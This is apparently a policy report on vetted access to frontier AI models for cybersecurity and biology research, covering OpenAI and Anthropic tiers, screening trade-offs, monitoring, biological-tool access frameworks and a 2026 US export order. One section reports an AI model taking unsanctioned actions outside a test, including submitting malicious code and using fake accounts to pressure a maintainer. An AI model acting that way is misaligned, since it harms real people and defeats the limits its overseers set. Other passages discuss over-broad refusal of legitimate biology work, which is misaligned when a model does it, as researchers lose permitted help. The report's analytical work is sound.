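Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue, though a few have Red as an exception. In October, OpenAI told them that from 20 November they could no longer use Blue through their own software unless they moved to a business account, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI also planned to train its models on individuals' Blue sessions from 29 November, even if they had turned training off. These sessions can contain clients' code and unrepaired flaws. After protests, OpenAI promised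 a way to opt out, and in November it told customers they could keep opting out. The change never applied to business customers. The vetting that established these researchers as trustworthy gave them no assurance about how OpenAI would treat their work.

### What OpenAI has published about results

The best-documented results are discoveries of software flaws. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, Shao reported. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Outside users have found flaws too. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* credits the EU's cybersecurity agency with finding four in software that EU institutions use, and a Polish response team with helping to find six in router software. These finds are good reasons to give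 defenders strong models, but they are weak evidence of how well the tiers work, since OpenAI could report the same finds if it had approved far too many people or far too few.

The figures on refusals come mostly from deliberately hard tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the company designed its fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models' scores do not represent normal traffic. On another test, Astra under Blue refused every task and GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, which implies a test of about 20. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards would interfere with legitimate work more than it wanted, but it did not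 estimate how often.

OpenAI has reported an increase in attempted misuse, including by hackers and by groups trying to copy its models' abilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. Its user numbers are equally vague. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and in November it said that "thousands" of professionals took part. Outsiders can't tell from this how many users have Red, or whether the programme grew between April and November.

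OpenAI has not said, in its announcements from February to September or on its help page, how many applicants it turned down, how many approved users it caught misusing their access, or how often Blue still blocks ordinary defensive work. Without these figures, an outsider cannot tell whether each tier gives the right level of access. If Blue users almost never abuse their access, OpenAI may be withholding a relaxed GPT-6.2 Astra from them for little benefit, but if it has caught many of them, even a relaxed GPT-6 Sol may be too much to give them.

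## How Anthropic vets applicants for security work

Anthropic, like OpenAI, relaxes its safeguards for security professionals it has vetted. It publishes a detailed list of the evidence it accepts from applicants, including certificates from outside bodies. Its current scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, took its current form in October 2026 and absorbed an earlier scheme for organisations that Anthropic had chosen itself.

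### From chosen partners to open applications

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 because it judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. One flaw the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for their use.

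Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic is selecting partners by how critical they are, as *Asymmetry by Design* recommends. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations.

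A week later, Anthropic split access between Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. A US export order soon interrupted this arrangement, but Anthropic has kept it for later versions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that, of the current versions, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, though Fable's safeguards intervened on some tasks. An approved user therefore gains little from Mythos on most work outside security and biology.

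Ordinary security teams had a separate route, the original Cyber Verification Program. It offered one level of access, and only to Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Approval lifted the blocks on dual-use work such as exploiting a flaw, but ransomware and other work that is almost always malicious stayed blocked for everyone. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes, and its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three tiers.

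### Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access

Every tier includes recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The tiers differ in how much the safeguards allow and in what Anthropic asks for in return.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, building exploits and attack tools | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight software |
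| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, software keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Red Team controls plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
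| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None set |

To qualify for Specialized Access, a company that operates a power grid must show that it is authorised to test such systems and list the work it cannot do under Red Team Access (a red team is a group that carries out authorised test attacks). Operating the grid is not enough on its own. Anthropic reviews the application together with the US government. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which knock a system offline) and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier.

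Anthropic tested the first two tiers with ten simulated multi-stage hacking operations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried each operation five times at each level. Ordinary safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the safeguards stopped 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. Few attempts succeeded under Defense Access, but a malicious member could keep trying, so that tier also depends on Anthropic noticing the failed attempts.

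The security controls make an approved account harder to steal. A software key, for instance, lets a customer's program use the model, and a thief can use it until it expires. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. The rule for Red Team Access is unclear, because Anthropic requires keys to be replaced every seven days in one part of its help page but tells administrators to turn keys off in another.

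Anthropic's software enforces the rules on keys by keeping a customer's workspace inactive until its settings comply. Anthropic also enforces its limits on users automatically. Every administrator counts towards these limits, and a customer that exceeds them loses the relaxed safeguards in all its workspaces until it is back within them. For background checks, Anthropic relies on the applicant's attestation.

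### Which certificates count, and for what

To prove their identity for Defense Access, individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants must also prove that they do security testing, for example with outside certificates.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it establishes |
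|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Organisation | An outside certifier found that the organisation manages information security under a recognised system |
| SOC 2 Type II report | Organisation | An independent accountant tested whether its controls worked over a period, usually several months |
| OSCP | Individual tester | The holder broke into test machines in a supervised practical exam |
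| CREST accreditation | Testing firm | CREST, a nonprofit industry body, assessed the firm's policies and testing methods |
| CREST Registered Tester | Individual tester | The holder passed CREST's exam in penetration testing |

A bank with its own red team needs to provide evidence about both itself and the team. For itself, the bank can provide an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 report, the cybersecurity section of its annual report, or evidence that it has run a bug bounty program for a year. For the team, it can provide members' certificates, published research or a redacted test report. The bank also confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Asking for both kinds of evidence is sensible because a bank can protect its data well and still employ poor testers.

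A firm that sells security testing needs only one proof in its own name, and the accepted proofs differ greatly in how much they show. One is CREST accreditation, which requires the firm to let an outside body examine how it works. Another is a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, and a firm may have that credit only because one employee found one flaw.

To qualify without any of these proofs, a smaller firm must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with certificates such as OSCP, and supply a client reference or redacted document from the past 12 months. A consultant who works alone can't meet the two-tester requirement, but can apply as an individual for Defense Access only.

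This evidence makes a false identity harder to keep up, especially because Anthropic prefers links to public registries and usually rejects screenshots and LinkedIn profiles, but it doesn't reveal intent. Anthropic may still reject a firm whose documents are in order. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it considers whether anyone could compel an applicant to hand over its access.

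### Selling services built on restricted access

Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems. A company that wants to use its access for paying customers needs a further approval for each service or product, and Anthropic can remove it from the programme if it goes ahead without one.

In a managed service, the company's staff use Claude on systems the customer owns or operates. The customer receives finished work, such as a list of flaws or repaired code, and never prompts the model. In a constrained product, customers use software built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. At first, Anthropic took only expressions of interest in constrained products. It now accepts applications for defensive ones that keep data for monitoring. Anthropic does not yet approve products whose customers can prompt the model.

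Anthropic explains its reasoning in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Misuse is most likely where a person can steer the model directly. Someone whose tool returns only suggested repairs cannot ask the model for an exploit.

A small hospital with no security staff might hire an approved firm to examine its network. Anthropic vets the firm instead of every hospital it serves. For approval, the firm describes how the service runs and what customers receive, names a security contact and has a company officer sign off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. The firm then takes over part of the checking, because it must confirm that the hospital owns the systems it wants examined.

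This arrangement guards against misuse, but it does little to protect the hospital from an exploitative supplier. Anthropic's list of what applicants should prepare does not cover price, accuracy or how easily a customer can leave. Firms nevertheless advertise their admission. Cycode, which sells software security tools, announced that it had gained "verified access". *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that another vendor had access to Anthropic's most advanced models, although in August the programme did not yet include Mythos. A hospital could easily mistake such an announcement for a certificate of quality.

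### What screening can and cannot do

Anthropic's help pages do not give its error rates, so this example uses invented numbers to show how such screening works. Suppose 100,000 applicants include 50 malicious ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 5% of the honest ones.

Malicious applicants admitted: 50 × 0.10 = 5

Honest applicants refused: 99,950 × 0.05 ≈ 5,000

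The reviewers also turn away 45 malicious applicants, so over 99% of the people they refuse are honest. This happens even with fairly accurate reviewers, because malicious applicants are rare.

Stricter reviewers might catch 98% of the malicious applicants but refuse 15% of the honest ones. They would then admit one attacker instead of five, and refuse about 15,000 honest applicants instead of 5,000. That is about 2,500 more honest applicants refused for each additional attacker kept out. This could be justified for Specialized Access, where one attacker might disrupt a power grid, but would be harder to justify for Defense Access, where the safeguards still stop most attacks.

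Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days. If they all reapplied once, and the second review were independent of the first, only about 250 honest applicants would still be refused, while the number of attackers admitted would rise from five to nine or ten. In practice the reviews are not independent, because an honest firm with unusual paperwork may fail twice for the same reason, and a fraudster may learn from the first refusal what to forge.

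### Power over the security industry

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argued that a security company's ability to compete now depends partly on access to models, which AI developers control. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios also noted that selective access is commercially convenient because a developer can earn money from a model while keeping it from the public.

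Glasswing partners may have had a large advantage over security firms outside the project, which had to compete without that help. The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

Anthropic has responded by widening access. In June it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It partly met that need with the October programme, which has published requirements and opens Mythos to individuals. But existing Glasswing members, which Anthropic chose before it published those requirements, move into Specialized Access, the highest tier, without fresh approval for the models they already use. Anthropic also suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security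 projects of this kind. For now, Anthropic runs the programme itself and involves the US government only for the top tier.

How a refused firm can contest the decision therefore matters. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the rules in force in July, admitted that the company would sometimes refuse eligible applicants by mistake, and offered an appeal form. The current rules tell refused applicants to apply again, ideally with stronger evidence. These applicants can still use the public models and any lower tier they qualify for.

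Reapplying is a reasonable remedy for a missing document, but it is little help to a firm that Anthropic refused because of its customers or the country it works in, since neither will change in a week. The rules contain no mention of an outside reviewer. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, so a firm that has built a managed service on Claude could lose that business because of how Anthropic interprets its own rules.

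### Monitoring and customers' privacy

By default, everyone in the programme must let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers, which helps it spot attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one works. Retention also helps when someone steals an honest customer's login, which vetting cannot prevent.

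The data retention requirement burdens customers who handle confidential information. A security team's prompts, for example, can describe unpatched flaws. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes Anthropic's earlier prediction that the policy would "be unpopular with customers".

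In November Anthropic released a test version of an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the 30 days of data in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys. The cloud service periodically runs Anthropic's software to scan the data for signs of an attack. If it finds any, both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert, but only the customer can read the conversations that triggered it. OpenAI was testing a similar system in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

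This answers most of the privacy complaint for large companies, but it weakens the check on customers. Anthropic cannot look at the evidence behind an alert, so it has to rely on the company to investigate, which the company will want to do if its login has been stolen but not if it is misusing the model. Independent researchers gain nothing, because the system is for organisations and Anthropic already keeps the conversations of people on individual plans.

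### When the model exceeds its instructions

Even perfect vetting would control only who uses the model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with good reason to be careful, was measuring the hacking skills of seven models when some of them acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

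In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI (2026) found that the incident caused no real-world harm. AISI had given the models live internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, so the test does not show how often an ordinary user would see such behaviour. But red teams also work with relaxed safeguards, often on internet-connected systems.

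*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper also reports similar results in models from other companies.

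Guarding against this kind of failure requires controls on the model's surroundings, such as limits on which outside systems it can reach and monitoring that can stop it partway through a task. A certificate or background check does not reduce this risk. Anthropic requires limits on outgoing network traffic for Red Team and Specialized Access, but does not list them among its requirements for Defense Access.

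## Access to AI tools for biology

Biologists use general-purpose models such as Claude to explain methods or plan experiments. They also use biological AI tools, which are narrower programs trained on biological data to do tasks such as predicting a protein's shape or designing a new protein. A tool that predicts how readily a new virus spreads between people can help a vaccine team, but it could also help someone make the virus more dangerous. Academic labs build many of these tools and often lack the money or staff to vet users as Anthropic does for security work.

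### Four levels of risk

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes a scheme that such labs could adopt. It was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. The developer gives each tool a risk level from 1 to 4. What a user must show to get access depends on that level and on whether the user wants to download the model or use it on the developer's servers.

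| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download it | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | General model of proteins or genomes from many kinds of organism, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Designs variants of a common gene therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
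| 4. High | Model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

The developer chooses a level by comparing the tool with a list of ways someone might misuse it. Three features can raise the level: training on new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms. New data matter because measurements on pathogens are scarce, so a model trained on unpublished measurements may do things no other model can. The gene therapy tool stays at level 3 because it probably wouldn't work for other viruses.

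The general model's place at level 2 is more debatable. It is there partly because nobody has tested its designs in a laboratory, but somebody could do that after release. A user who downloads the model could also train it further on pathogen data. Its risk might then rise when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

Carter and Butchello concede that there is no established method for assigning the levels. Toh and Jain's tiers also lack one, although worked examples at least give developers something to compare a new tool with.

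To verify an "identifiable, legitimate" user, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. A user who also needs a reason for access shows government identification or joins a call, and demonstrates a link to science, such as publications or conference talks. Before releasing a level 4 tool for download, the developer also checks the project itself, perhaps by reading grant documents or contacting one of the applicant's colleagues.

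Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from those used by companies that make DNA to order. Those companies go further when an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, and often ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. The difference is reasonable because the companies ship physical material, while an AI tool supplies only information.

### Why hosting lowers the requirements

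Above level 1, a hosted tool requires the same check as a downloadable tool one level lower. The developer can start out knowing less about the users of a hosted tool because it can monitor their use, which it cannot do after a download. It can notice an unusual number or pattern of requests, screen requests for dangerous pathogens, and ask heavy users for more evidence.

A developer can also release some parts of a model and keep others. Publishing the code alone lets other scientists judge the method. Publishing the training data too lets a skilled user with enough computing power rebuild the model. Google DeepMind already takes a similar approach with AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures. Anyone can use a hosted version, while academics and other noncommercial users can download the weights. Both safety and commercial interests shape such arrangements.

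Hosting can help honest users too. A free download is little use to a lab that has no suitable computers and nobody who can run the code, whereas a hosted version may need only a web browser. But hosting also makes the tool easier for an unskilled malicious user, and at level 2 the host does not have to identify its users. Carter and Butchello admit that many of the monitoring methods are underdeveloped. Lenient terms are therefore easier to justify at level 2, where a tool can do little harm, than at level 4.

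### What six organisations learned

Carter and Butchello interviewed people at six organisations that had set up managed access or were considering it. The burden depended heavily on the organisation's size. Staff at US national laboratories were confident they had the computers, lawyers and vetting procedures they needed. One small international organisation had built a tool that disguises dangerous genetic sequences to test whether DNA companies' screening would catch them. It expected to spend staff time on every applicant and perhaps to pay lawyers for data agreements. A small foundation that shares datasets had already spent heavily on legal work because one licence did not suit all its contributors. Several interviewees wanted standard licences they could copy.

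Deciding what to restrict was also difficult. One national laboratory consulted biosecurity experts but had no established method for weighing their advice. Another had an easier time because its government sponsor told it to restrict its model, which predicts how an epidemic would spread through the US population. The laboratory runs the model itself and briefs federal agencies on the results. Very few journals will publish findings from a model that other scientists cannot examine, so the restriction has kept its researchers from publishing some of their work.

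These interviews are good evidence about the work of setting up a scheme, but they contain almost no evidence about whether the schemes stop misuse. Some of the organisations were still designing theirs, and the foundation's controls mainly protected its contributors' right to publish first. The findings support Carter and Butchello's suggestion that several developers share a platform, with one staff to vet users and one set of licences. A funder could run the platform for scientists it already knows, whose projects would be easier to confirm.

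### Institutions that vouch for researchers

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that the researcher's employer do most of the vetting. Its argument starts from the limits of screening software, which can compare a newly designed protein with known toxins and pathogens but may miss a dangerous design that resembles none of them. Nobody can yet predict reliably from a protein's sequence whether it will cause disease. A developer may therefore learn more by checking the user than the design.

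Their scheme has three layers of checks, which the paper calls tiers, and every user goes through all three. Suppose a university virologist wants to use a hosted tool for designing proteins. The virologist applies to the university, which confirms the applicant's identity and role and vouches for the project. The developer opens the account if the university is on its list of trusted institutions, but refuses anyone who is on a government sanctions or terrorism list or has a conviction under biological weapons laws.

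Software then screens the tool's output. If the virologist is developing an influenza vaccine, some designs will look like parts of the influenza virus and set off an alert. A reviewer can see that they fit the declared project and let the work continue. If the user had declared a study of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, the same designs would prompt a closer investigation. Comparing the output with the declared project makes imperfect screening more useful, because the software only has to find a mismatch and a person can judge the danger.

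The last layer is monitoring users' behaviour over time. Repeated alerts or odd patterns of access may look suspicious together even when each is innocent on its own. A person reviews the evidence before the user loses access. An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse tools may lose access for all its researchers. Developers would share lists of excluded users so that those users could not move to another tool.

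Feldman and colleagues took the idea from "know your customer" rules, which require banks to help prevent money laundering. A bank confirms a customer's identity, checks sanctions lists, examines risky customers more closely and watches for suspicious transactions. Feldman and colleagues point out that payment systems still handle large volumes every day under these rules. This suggests that most honest customers can tolerate the checks, but it does not show that the checks stop criminals. The paper doesn't report how much banks spend on the checks, how much laundered money they catch or how many honest customers they turn away, all of which a developer would want to know before copying the system.

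The comparison also fails because banks and AI developers need to meet different standards of success. Money laundering is common, so banks have many past cases to learn from, and stopping even part of it does some good. Attempts to make biological weapons are rare, so developers have few examples to help them decide what should trigger an alert, and missing a single attempt could be catastrophic. Banks can also sometimes freeze the money, but developers can't take back a design that a user has copied.

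The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, is a closer precedent. The government decides which pathogens and toxins to control and screens the people who handle them, while each laboratory manages daily access. Feldman and colleagues would let developers start such checks voluntarily, and suggest that research funders could later make them a condition of grants.

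Vouching fails when the institution is complicit. Feldman and colleagues concede that a state could set up a front institution, and that a patient insider might avoid detection. Real affiliations can also mislead. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a grant application linked to a military research institute that presented its researchers as civilians. Feldman and colleagues also accept that their scheme would do nothing about biological models that people can already download.

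### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

The two companies' programmes cover general-purpose models, and both companies do the vetting themselves. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* set out these conditions in September 2026:

- Only organisations can apply, and the person who submits the form must have a verifiable identity, affiliation and authority to do so.
- The research must fit the institution's mission. Approved uses can include vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching.
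- The form covers channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by staff, and a named person who monitors access.
- The organisation must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.
- If someone uses its credentials in breach of the terms, the organisation must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities to third parties. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to this.

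OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund. These terms are in some ways stricter than those Carter and Butchello propose for even the riskiest hosted tool. Carter and Butchello would ask who the user is and why the user needs the tool, but would not require the user's employer to insure the developer.

Approval covers OpenAI's mainline models. The company directs organisations that want its most capable biology models to a separate offering, GPT-Rosalind, which it describes as for frontier life sciences research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another route, for selected institutions that already have a service agreement and ask their account representative for an application. Models under that programme give more detail on dual-use topics but still refuse to help with weapons. The September form is open to organisations with no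 earlier contract.

Anthropic was slower to open its programme to applicants. In late August, it said it was setting up access for life scientists in partnership with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. By mid-November, researchers could apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work.

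By default, Anthropic's 30-day data retention also applies to life scientists who use Mythos 5.2. Security customers who already have an exemption can keep it until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists, which could matter to a drug company whose prompts describe unpatented molecules.

### The cost of a weaker model

Biologists without approval have to use the public models with their safeguards. When Fable 5 launched, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, took over its biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic calls the switch a fallback. AI researchers objected, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports, and their complaint was understandable because Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery.

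Anthropic says it deliberately blocked almost all biology because a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Programmers and office workers therefore got the model sooner, but biologists could barely use it in their field.

Anthropic also builds in a safety margin, so the classifier blocks some requests that are very probably harmless but close to what it is meant to block. The August retraining narrowed that margin, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

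The 85% figure counts justified fallbacks as well as mistaken ones, so it is not an error rate. It is also little help in judging the effect on professional researchers, because the change mainly helped people asking about symptoms, test results or coursework, and doctors and nurses doing clinical work. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. OpenAI also acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, but gives no figure.

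How much a biologist loses depends on the weaker model. By August, the blocked requests were going to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so a fallback cost less than it had in June. Anthropic later tested newer models on designing proteins that bind to a chosen target:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 85.1% |
| Opus 5.5, without safeguards | 82.6% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 79.1% |

Opus 5.5 performed almost as well as the restricted Mythos 5.2 and better than the previous Mythos model. At least on this task, approved users benefit less from a more capable model than from looser safeguards, which ordinary Opus users do not get.

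A capable fallback is also more useful to someone with bad intentions. In another case that Singh describes, a researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan work on bird flu that could have been used for good or harm. The classifiers kept the researcher away from Anthropic's stronger models, but the work continued on weaker ones until Anthropic intervened. A fallback reduces the help a user gets but doesn't end it, and it protects less as the weaker models improve, unless their safeguards become stricter.

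### Researchers without a recognised institution

A rule that only organisations may apply excludes some people before anyone looks at their work. Independent security researchers with a record of reporting flaws may qualify for Anthropic's lowest security tier, as Help Net Security reported. OpenAI's biology form has no equivalent route for a freelance scientist who analyses genetic data. A two-person company could apply, but its owners might be afraid to accept the liability clause.

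Feldman and colleagues think such exclusions do little harm. A biological design usually has no practical effect until somebody tests it in a laboratory, and laboratory work normally requires an institution or a formal collaboration. They see little reason for someone who has neither to get unsupervised access to a tool that could design a pandemic virus. Their argument is persuasive for the most dangerous tools but much less so for a general protein model. A student can learn a lot from comparing harmless enzymes on a computer, and under the NTI framework could use a hosted level 2 model without any check.

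Feldman and colleagues propose sponsorship for people outside institutions. A university could apply on behalf of an independent researcher, vet the person and take responsibility for what happens. But the university gains little from helping a stranger and could damage its own researchers' access if the stranger misuses the tool. Feldman and colleagues would also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. That seems unfair, since a university may refuse only because its lawyers are cautious or nobody there knows the applicant. The proposal leaves appeals to each developer.

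Researchers in poorer countries can have an institution and still fail the test. Feldman and colleagues suggest signs of trustworthiness that include a biosafety committee, government-funded research under established oversight and an existing relationship with the developer. A careful new laboratory in Malawi might have none of these. Several interviewees told Carter and Butchello that measures of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions. Carter and Butchello would let applicants without an institutional email address show membership of a relevant scientific group or give a reasonable explanation of their affiliation. One interviewee wanted a person rather than software to judge such evidence. This would be fairer, but it takes staff time that small developers lack.

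Carter and Butchello therefore ask research funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who host their tools and manage access properly. These developers could then serve laboratories that cannot afford their own hardware, and still monitor how people use the tools. Cheap access does not remove the other restrictions. Anthropic's free subscriptions for scientists, announced in August, still limited biologists to Opus-class models.

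Who runs a hosted tool also affects who can use it. Some foreign scientists might find it hard to use a platform run by the US government. One interviewee warned that scientists may hesitate to identify themselves if they fear that their research interests could bring funding cuts or intimidation. Free computing would not help these scientists, but a hosted tool they could use anonymously would.

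## The US order that withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government controlled who could use Anthropic's two newest models. Its order divided people by nationality, unlike any of Anthropic's own tiers. All customers immediately lost access to both models.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released the models on Tuesday 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected defenders. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, which immediately required it to have a government licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling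 both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June, after two weeks of negotiation, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which listed the approved organisations in an annex and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

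Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

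### An export rule for a model that stayed in the country

The order was issued under export law, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

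Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), says that using those grounds against every foreign person, regardless of country, is unprecedented.

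The order also reached people inside the United States, through the "deemed export" rule. When a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the country, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt.

It is doubtful that this law covers a hosted model, since users see its answers but never receive the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. According to Mayer Brown, BIS also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked this power.

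The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on the answers. But the deemed export rule already excludes a similar case: it does not cover object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can sometimes recover the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that particular answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a controlled hacking tool. This could justify a ban on the whole model only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop such answers.

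### Why a rule about nationality shut out everyone

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Email addresses and payment cards do not show citizenship. Neither does location, since a French student in Boston is a foreign national and an American on holiday in Paris is not.

Many people also reach a model through another company's software. If a sales program sends its users' questions to Fable 5, Anthropic deals with the software company and may know nothing about the person typing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that businesses might have to control which employees and contractors could reach a restricted model, even indirectly.

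More time would have solved only part of the problem. Anthropic now checks the identity of individuals who apply for its security programme, but it accepts a driving licence, which does not prove citizenship. It could require passports from a small vetted group, but requiring them from the hundreds of millions of people it had offered Fable 5 to would exclude many Americans who have no passport or would not send one to an AI company.

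Nationality is also poor evidence of what someone will do with a model. The test allowed access to an American criminal but denied it to some of the Anthropic researchers best placed to repair the safeguards. The letter of 26 June dropped the test for approved organisations and let their foreign staff in. As a result, Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government knew who would be using it. The case for Fable 5 rested on safeguards that the government doubted.

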